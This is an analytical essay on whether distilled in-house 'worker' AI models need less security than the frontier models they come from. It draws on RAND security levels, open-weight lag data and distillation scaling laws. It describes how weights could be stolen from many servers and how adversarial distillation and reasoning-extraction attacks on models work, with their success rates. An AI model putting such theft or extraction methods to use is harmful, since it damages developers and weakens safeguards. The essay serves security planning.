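# Whether Distilled Worker Models Are Themselves Worth Stealing

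## What worker models are and why a laboratory would use them

A worker model is a small AI model that a developer trains from its own strongest model and runs in many copies to do the company's research and engineering. The developer keeps the strongest model under the tightest security it can manage, but protects the workers less strictly because people and programs all over the company need them every day. Whether that weaker protection is good enough depends on what a thief would gain by stealing a worker.

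A thief would want the worker's weights, the learned numbers that turn a model's input into its output. Anyone who has them can run and retrain the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains the attraction partly by cost, citing estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a finished model to process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights.

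Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns Canberra a probability of 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. An untrained student assigns them 50, 40 and 10 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the quantity −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The quantity starts at about 0.74 and can fall no lower than about 0.38, when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, which a textbook would leave out. Developers can also train the student on text the teacher has written, such as worked solutions to programming problems, without using the probabilities.

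A student is one kind of derivative, a term that covers any model made from another by distillation, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data), pruning (deleting weights) or compression. Developers already distil their own models. In 2025, Meta kept its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in-house as a teacher and released smaller students as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Unlike those students, a worker stays in-house and does the developer's own research.

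### How the arrangement would run

The developer first trains its strongest model and keeps it at one sealed site, which admits few people and lets little data out. The model works through a large stock of research tasks, such as repairing training code or designing an experiment and interpreting the results. The developer then trains a smaller model, the worker, on the outputs. It moves the worker's weights out of the sealed site and installs them on its ordinary research clusters, where thousands of copies write code, start experiments and report what happened. Problems the workers can't solve go back to the strongest model as text. When a stronger model arrives, the developer distils a new worker from it and retires the old one.

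Research needs many copies of a model because most of it consists of separate jobs that can run side by side. *AI 2027*, a fictional but heavily footnoted forecast published in April 2025, describes a company called OpenBrain that by June 2027 uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its strongest model, Agent-3, and another 25 percent for experiments. OpenBrain later releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled version that is ten times cheaper. If the workers cost a tenth as much to run, 250,000 copies would need only 0.6 percent of OpenBrain's computing power, and the saving could increase the computing power available for experiments by more than a fifth. That would matter because a shortage of computing power holds research back in the scenario.

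Developers seem to benefit greatly from using their best models in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic reported a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its unreleased Mythos Preview model. A laboratory that gave its staff and automated researchers a weaker worker model would lose some of that gain. If cost and ability were the only considerations, a developer might well use both kinds of model. The stronger reason for keeping the best model away from daily work is security.

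Each copy of a model's weights is another target for theft. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy. Protecting the main copy does not prevent this, so RAND recommends, from its second security level upwards, gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. More sites also mean more administrators to bribe and more suppliers to compromise. In the theft described in *AI 2027*, attackers with an insider's credentials take about 4 percent of the weights file from each of some 25 servers running the same model, and get the whole file in under two hours.

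*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) observes that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one that the public can use, and may be harder. That seems right, but a developer considering workers would compare them with a sealed site rather than with a product on public servers. A few hundred thousand copies on research clusters look exposed by that standard.

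### Who has proposed it

No published proposal found so far describes this arrangement in full. Several sources describe parts of it, usually while discussing something else.

RAND came across the idea in 2024 and set it aside. Its list of recommended protections leaves out "network distillation", along with pruning, on the ground that there was little evidence that they work, though it allowed that they might turn out to be useful. (Distillation also appears on RAND's list of attacks, since an outsider can train a student on the answers of a model that the developer offers as a service.)

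*AI 2027* includes nearly every element of this arrangement but reverses the roles. OpenBrain gives the research to its strongest model and sells the distilled one to the public. Two footnotes come closer to the worker-model arrangement. According to one, each automated coder built on Agent-3 may be a collection of smaller or specialised models to which Agent-3 delegates parts of the task. In the other, a distilled model, at a tenth of the running cost, checks the work of the later, more powerful Agent-4. Both describe small models doing internal work for a large one, though neither mentions theft.

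The closest thing to an engineering plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states. One of its primary use cases is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The standard would keep the weights of "covered models", those past a capability threshold that the developer chooses, in isolated weight enclaves. The experiments that AI models conduct would run outside the enclaves, on a wider network that still has no connection to the outside world. If a worker fell below the threshold, the developer could keep it on that wider network.

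Outsiders cannot easily tell how far laboratories already work this way. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether the models they use for research, evaluation and making training data are distilled or fine-tuned variants of their public ones. They argue that this would aid oversight, because knowing a model's family helps outsiders infer what safety training it had and trace behaviour from one generation to the next. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but according to the paper neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

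### The five security levels

The protection a worker needs is usually described on RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. For SL5, RAND requires only that this claim be plausible. RAND developed the scale after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists the attacker classes with their budgets and team sizes.

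| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about ten experienced people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
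| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

Some steps are much harder than others. SL2 mostly requires applying good practice consistently. At SL3, authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. SL5 requires a completely isolated network, except for models in production use, and gives security clear priority over availability. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

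A research director would understandably want the daily work to happen below SL5, and RAND's framework does not forbid it. The report applies only to models whose weights are critical to secure, and RAND expects that security measures may come to depend on each model's assessed risk. RAND also suggests that the measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed. The developer would then have to show that its worker is safe to keep under weaker security.

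### The argument for protecting workers less

Nobody seems to have written the case down in full, but it would go something like this.

1. The worker is well below the strongest model. It is smaller, and a student copies its teacher imperfectly. One can express the gap as the worker lag, the number of months by which the worker's capability trails that of the strongest model.
2. The worker lacks the teacher's distinctive knowledge. The developer decides which outputs go into the distillation. It can leave out dangerous material, such as the biology of weapons, and it can leave out its own algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind a model as distinct from the weights.
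3. A thief could not make up the difference. Getting from the worker back to the teacher would take the teacher's outputs, or else the data, computing power and know-how that produced the teacher, and a thief who had all that would have little reason to steal a worker.
4. So a lower security level suffices for the worker. If the teacher needs SL5, the worker might do with SL3 or SL4.

The first three premises are claims of fact, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A worker could be much weaker than its teacher in general and still contain information about the one training technique that a rival lacks. It could also contain no secret information and still come close to matching the teacher after a few weeks of further training.

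The argument also omits a comparison with what the thief could get for free. RAND points out that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that its maker has published. The open-weight lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the strongest model. If the worker lag is longer than the open-weight lag, a thief could download a better model, at least in general capability. If it is shorter, the thief gains something by stealing the worker, but premise 1 alone does not establish whether the gain is small.

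### The argument that a good worker is worth stealing

On the opposing view, a developer will give its research to a smaller model only if that model can do the research. A worker that makes too many mistakes wastes experiments, and the computing power to run them is the scarce resource. The developer therefore has a strong reason to keep the worker lag short, and each improvement that makes the arrangement more useful also makes premise 1 less true.

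Ability at AI research is also what a state would steal a model for. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as laboratories approach automated research, the economic value of their best models will come increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers. They think rival states will have strong incentives to acquire such models. A worker is a model picked for its research ability. It also takes little compute to run, which helps a thief with fewer chips as much as it helps the developer.

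Premise 2 has a similar problem, because an assistant that improves a training program has to work with the developer's techniques. If the developer trains those techniques into the worker, they are in its weights. If the developer supplies them as documents while the worker runs, they are stored on the same clusters as the worker, and an intruder may steal both. A later RAND report, which extends the security levels from weights to algorithmic insights, describes the insights as spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. Running a few hundred thousand workers would add that many more places where an intruder could find the insights.

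Some harms from a stolen worker model don't depend on how far it lags behind its teacher. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the distilled Agent-3-mini is clearly weaker than Agent-3. An outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, much of which OpenBrain had removed from Agent-3's training, and it then gives amateurs instructions that look alarmingly effective. The government concludes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The scenario proves nothing about real models, but it shows how premise 1 could be true and the conclusion false, because a model can be well behind the best and still be capable enough for its theft to be a catastrophe.

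Defenders of the looser rule can use the same scenario to argue that a stolen worker might give a thief a lot of labour but not much direction. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 amount to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but they make the company's algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments take computing power and coding is only part of research. Choosing which experiments to run, which researchers call taste, is harder to train into a model. When the Chinese project in the story steals an earlier model, it still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. But OpenBrain also keeps its human engineers on to supply some of the taste. A serious rival laboratory would already have such people, and might be short of labour instead.

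## What makes stolen model weights valuable

A stolen model's value depends on how much more the thief gains from it than from the best model they could otherwise get, and on how long that advantage lasts. The developer's training costs don't affect this value. Anyone can now download a much better model than GPT-4, so a thief who stole GPT-4's original weights today would gain almost nothing.

A stolen worker model is valuable only if it is better than the best model the thief could get another way. The thief could download an open-weight model, distil one from the answers of a commercial model, or use a model it has already built. A laboratory with a good model of its own therefore gains less from the same stolen file than a group without one.

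### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

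For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's.

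Epoch thinks it may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

### The months-of-lead rule

Suppose that the best open-weight model trails the strongest model by g months and a worker trails it by w months. The open-weight model is then as good as the strongest model was g months ago, and the worker is as good as the strongest model was w months ago. The worker's lead over open models, in months, is

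lead = g − w

The same number is roughly how long the thief's lead will last. A stolen worker doesn't improve unless the thief trains it further, while open models keep improving. If open models stay the same distance behind the strongest model, they will reach the worker's level g − w months after the theft.

If open models lag the frontier by four months, as Epoch estimates, and the worker trails it by two, stealing the worker gives the thief a two-month lead over open models. Epoch has estimated that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, so the thief starts about 2.3 points ahead. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart. The lead halves after one month and is gone after two. If the worker instead trails the frontier by six months, open models are two months ahead of it, and the thief would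 do better to download one.

A longer lead is worth disproportionately more. A four-month lead starts at 4.7 points, twice the advantage of a two-month lead, and takes twice as long to run out, so the total advantage over time is four times as large. For the same reason, a thief who needs a month to get the stolen model running loses half of a two-month lead and most of its benefit. An intruder with lasting access could keep the lead by stealing each new worker as it arrived.

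The rule also depends on how the lag is measured. At 14 points a year, Epoch's 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months, not four. The lenient test probably explains most of the difference. Using the 8-point gap, a worker two months behind the strongest model would lead the open models by 5.7 points, more than twice the figure above. Progress also comes in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another composite index, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but scored 51 when the best closed model had reached 60.

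Both lags must also be measured from the same strongest model. Epoch's comparison covers models with public test results, but a worker's teacher may be unreleased. If the developer keeps its best model in-house for three months before selling it, open models that trail the best product by four months trail the teacher by seven. A worker two months behind that teacher would then be five months ahead of the open models.

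### Longer lags on other tests

Government testers have mostly found longer lags than Epoch's headline figure. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

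CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall performance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in cyber skills.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on cyber skills in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. The newest figure,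 from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of the index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so it is hard to know whether the gap has widened again.

The table applies the rule to each measurement, for a worker two months behind the strongest model and for one six months behind.

| Measurement | Open-weight lag | Lead with a 2-month worker lag | Lead with a 6-month worker lag |
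|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| The same, with the stricter test | 6 months | 4 months | None |
| CAISI, five fields, May 2026 | About 8 months | About 6 months | About 2 months |
| CAISI, overall, July 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months | None |
| AISI, cyber tasks only, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months | At most 1 month |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months | At most 1 month |

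By most of these measurements, a worker with a two-month lag still has a lead of about four months or more. The cyber rows use the worker's general lag, but its lag in cyber skills may be larger or smaller.

### Skills that a general index misses

A model's average score can hide a great strength or weakness in one skill. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, did better on cyber tests than any earlier open-weight model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, for none of the flaws, while the leading closed models achieved it for an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, as a thief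 with the weights could. A distilled worker that kept this skill would give a thief something Kimi K3 lacked, even if the worker's average score were lower.

The same point applies to research skills, which are the reason for having workers. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real faults in software, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 75 percent and GPT-5.5 a score of 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't tune a model for a test they haven't seen, so the PortBench result is probably the better guide to how the models would handle a laboratory's own code. A rival might therefore gain more from a worker that is good at engineering than we would expect from the general lag.

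### Distilling from a model on sale

A rival that doesn't have a model's weights can still distil from it through the developer's public service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses for the model's answers. They can serve as new training examples for the rival's own model, the student, or show step-by-step reasoning for it to imitate. The rival can also have the stronger model remove errors from existing training data, or grade the student's attempts at difficult problems so that the student learns from its successes.

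Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good solutions.

How much time distillation saves is disputed. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the strongest claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies and say it gives those companies "significantly shorter" timelines and lower costs. They name the models that several of the companies queried, but don't estimate how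 many months any company saved. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with those models' release dates of August and September 2025.

CNAS argues that the Chinese companies distilling American models are technically skilled, well funded and in fierce competition with one another, so they would be unlikely to keep distilling if it didn't help. But it concedes that nobody can yet measure the effect. A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect either. Chinese models are closest to American ones on science and engineering tests, where distillation may help most, but a developer with limited computing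 power might well prioritize those skills anyway.

Doubters are right that the effect of distillation hasn't been measured, but their argument about DeepSeek is weaker. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, against 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. However, Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the US agencies say that DeepSeek also queried OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against the distillers, call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, because another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of the training data and don't always improve the result. Distillation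 probably saves some time, but no published evidence shows whether that means weeks or many months.

This uncertainty matters less to the value of a stolen worker than it might seem, because the companies that the agencies accuse also make the leading open-weight models. The measured open-weight lag therefore already includes whatever help they get from distillation. If American developers stopped that distillation, the lag would presumably grow, and every stolen worker would be worth more. That may not happen soon. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost of distilling or lower the quality of the resulting models.

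### What the weights give that queries do not

Someone who holds the weights can read the model's full output probabilities. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, a customer of a public service would usually see only the word "Canberra", not the 2 percent probability that the teacher gave Melbourne. The customer could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. Melbourne would appear twice on average, but the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate would be imprecise. The model also makes such a choice for every token it writes, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that distillers have obtained these probabilities or the models' full private reasoning. CNAS, however, says that carefully written prompts can still get American models to reveal reasoning steps that their developers try to hide.

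A thief can also run the stolen model as often as its own chips allow, while a distiller has to keep buying access and avoiding detection. Anthropic traced the three Chinese campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Wildeford and Bearman describe a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The US agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. These defences don't work against someone with a copy of the weights, and they don't completely stop distillers either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

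A distiller also cannot collect answers that a public service refuses to give. In *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the news site The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 failed to build the most serious browser attacks. Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks. The explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but fits GLM-5.2 less well. If filters were the main obstacle, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in cyber skills than in general, but CAISI found the reverse. Still, a thief with the weights could switch off such filters and use or copy whatever skills they had blocked.

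Outsiders cannot query a worker if its developer uses it only in-house. They can distil from the developer's products instead, which is a reasonable substitute as long as the products are about as good as the worker. But a worker trained from an unreleased model might be better than anything on sale. Theft would be most valuable in that case. The developer could reduce that value by selling the worker to the public, but that would give rivals a better model to distil from.

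### How the value varies between thieves

A state with its own leading laboratory should compare the worker with that laboratory's best model or the best open-weight model, whichever is better. The open-weight model is sometimes better. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only as a service, scored 149.1, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. A laboratory might also have a stronger unreleased model, which would reduce the worker's lead.

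Even a short lead could be valuable to such a laboratory, because it would use the worker for research. CNAS warns that gains may compound once AI speeds up AI development. If two months with a better research assistant produced a better next model, the laboratory would keep some of the benefit after the worker was out of date. It could also train its own models on the worker's full output probabilities, which no public service would give it. The worker's low computing needs would particularly suit a Chinese laboratory, since export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power.

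A weaker state has no comparable model of its own, so the open-weight lag is the right comparison for it. According to an analysis cited by Wildeford and Bearman, Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine, on systems with no outside connection. A model available only through a public service would be useless there. A stolen worker model would run on those systems, but so does a free download, and a government seems unlikely to mount a $10 million operation to gain two points on a general index. It might do so for a six-month lead, or for one military skill that the open models lack.

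Most criminal groups need a model that is good enough for a particular job and that nobody is monitoring. Open-weight models already meet much of this need. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks on software. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of its ten attempts, and AISI estimated that an attempt of that length on GLM-5.2 cost about $46. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A gang with access to such models would have little reason to break into an AI laboratory for a slightly better general model. It would have more reason to steal a distilled worker model that could do something like the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed to carry out. It could also steal the worker to sell it, and the price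 would then depend on what the buyer, perhaps a state, could otherwise get.

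## How much of a teacher's capability a student keeps

The worker lag depends on how small the developer makes the worker and how much of the teacher's ability the worker keeps after distillation. Students learn much of their teachers' skill at mathematics and programming but pick up new facts less reliably. There is less evidence about how well they learn the long research tasks that a worker would be used for.

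### Three ways of distilling

The most direct method is the one in the example about Australia's capital, where the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer can combine this with ordinary training on text, where only the token that really came next counts. Training then lowers

(1 − λ) × (loss on the real text) + λ × (loss against the teacher's probabilities)

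where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the student learns only from the teacher.

A second method uses only the text the teacher writes. The teacher solves a large number of problems, the developer throws out the wrong solutions, and the student trains to reproduce the rest. This method is weak because the student practises only on the teacher's text. A good teacher rarely makes a sign error partway through a proof, so the student seldom sees how to recover from one, though it will make such errors more often than the teacher does. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

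On-policy distillation is a way round the mismatch. The student attempts the problem itself, and the teacher then gives every token of the attempt a score, usually

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the untrained student from the earlier example answers "Sydney". The student gave that answer a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gives it 8 percent, so it scores log(0.08 / 0.40), or about −1.6. "Canberra" would score log(0.90 / 0.50), or about +0.6. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, but an attempt often earns only a single mark for being right or wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on each of the attempt's several thousand tokens.

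### What only the developer can do

Only the developer of a closed teacher model has the full probabilities needed to score a student's attempts token by token. An outsider can still ask the teacher to mark an attempt in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that malicious users can get a model to explain its whole marking method, including how it spots errors and weighs different factors, and then train a student on the explanation. The explanation is useful to them but much coarser than a score for every token.

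The developer also has the teacher's private reasoning, which outsiders have sometimes managed to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports a similar fall, from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, for attacks on reasoning about the current request. These are OpenAI's own tests, and real attackers may find methods it didn't try. Still, exclusive access to the reasoning seems to have gone from a weak advantage to a much stronger one recently.

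A developer can also make the teacher and the student from the same earlier model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (August 2026) suggests that this helps. It compares on-policy distillation from teachers that share the student's origin with distillation from unrelated teachers. Students of related teachers came close to their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, even on Chinese-language and longer problems that were absent from training. Unrelated teachers produced smaller gains, even when they were better at mathematics themselves. In one comparison, however, the related teacher had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), like the student, while the unrelated one had 7 billion, so the difference in size may explain part of the result.

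Some methods also need earlier versions of the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes one that can use the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions shows which behaviors the teacher acquired during that training, so the student can learn those without copying everything else about the teacher. A rival with access only to the finished teacher can't make this comparison.

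An in-house student should be better than an outsider's copy of the same size, because the developer can do everything the outsider can and has better material. It is harder to say how much better the student will be, but OpenAI has measured the effect of one of these advantages.

### OpenAI's test of exact reasoning

OpenAI tested how much cyber skill a student gains from training on its teacher's private reasoning. It trained two students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. OpenAI compared the two students, then compared them again after giving both reinforcement learning.

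After the first stage, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study. After reinforcement learning, it did better only with the most computing power that OpenAI let the students use while answering, and did worse with less. One possible explanation is that exact reasoning teaches a student to think at length, which helps only if it has enough computing power to do so.

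OKDIARIO adds that OpenAI still took the results to suggest that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells models whose reasoning it hides. The results at smaller budgets suggest otherwise, and fit better with *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which found that students trained on approximate reasoning can gain as much as those trained on the full hidden reasoning.

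The study suggests that in-house material gives a developer's workers a large advantage early in training and a smaller, conditional one later. A developer could train both kinds of student and keep whichever did better at the budget it planned to use. A thief who stole a worker trained on exact reasoning would benefit most if he had enough chips to run it with long reasoning.

### The distillation scaling law

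OpenAI's two students were the same size, so the study can't show how much ability a smaller student would lose. The most thorough controlled evidence on that comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Apple. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text.

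They measured each model by its loss, which is the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the token that really came next). Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of about 2.3. Their law predicts the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation:

Lₛ = Lₜ + K × (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

K = (1 / Lₜ^c₀) × (1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ L₀))^(1 / f₁))^(−c₁ f₁)

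| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lₛ | The student's loss on real text after distillation |
| Lₜ | The teacher's loss on real text |
| L₀ | The loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
| Nₛ | The student's number of parameters, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary |
| Dₛ | The number of tokens used in distillation |
| K | How hard the teacher is for this student to imitate |
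| A, B, α, β, γ | Positive constants that set how fast the penalty shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer |
| c₀, c₁ | Positive constants that set how strongly K depends on the teacher's loss |
| d₁ | The ratio of Lₜ to L₀ at which that dependence changes |
| f₁ | A positive constant that sets how gradual the change is |

As the student grows and trains on more tokens, the last bracket in the first line shrinks towards zero, and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, including when Busbridge and colleagues extrapolated from weaker models to stronger ones.

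With enough data or computing power, a student of a given size does at least as well with ordinary training on real text as with distillation. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's training stays below a certain amount, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer making workers meets the second condition because it trains its strongest model anyway. If it had to train a teacher just to make one student, it would get a better student by spending the same computing power on ordinary training.

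This suggests that distillation is an efficient way to bring a small model to the limit of what it can do, but doesn't raise that limit. If so, the worker lag depends largely on how good small models can become and how soon they catch up with today's best models.

The law can't be used to calculate a present-day worker's lag in months. The largest model in the study had 12.6 billion parameters, while Alibaba was already distilling from one with 235 billion in 2025. The study also measured models by their loss, or error, in predicting web text, and a small difference in loss may go with a large difference in the ability to repair a training program. The models also didn't go through reinforcement learning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that these scaling relationships come from pretraining (a model's first, general stage of training) on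 existing text. The fitted constants are therefore unlikely to hold for a worker, but researchers have since found one of the law's main features, the capacity gap, in reasoning models too.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the formula, a better teacher has a lower loss, which reduces the first term, Lₜ, but increases the penalty, K, because a more accurate teacher is harder for the student to imitate. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.3 and a penalty of 0.10 produces a student with a loss of 2.40. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.1 and a penalty of 0.20, produces a better student, with a loss of 2.30. But with a still better teacher, with a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.35, the student's loss rises to 2.35. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues argue that it reflects a difference in the ability to learn, and that a difference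 in size is only one cause of that difference.

The same thing happens when students learn to reason. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the teachers by reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics, then distilled them on-policy. The smallest student's accuracy fell from 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0 percent with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7 percent with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The largest student kept improving with larger teachers, from 77.7 to 87.3 percent.

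Bao and colleagues also fitted a law to the best accuracy that each student reached:

1 − G = 0.97 × N^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × (1 − Gₜ)^(0.95)

Here G is the student's best accuracy, N its size in billions of parameters, T the teacher's size and Gₜ the teacher's accuracy. The law sets T equal to N for any teacher larger than the student. The two size terms then almost cancel, and the student makes errors about as often as a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. On these problems, a much bigger teacher gave the student little that it couldn't have learned without one.

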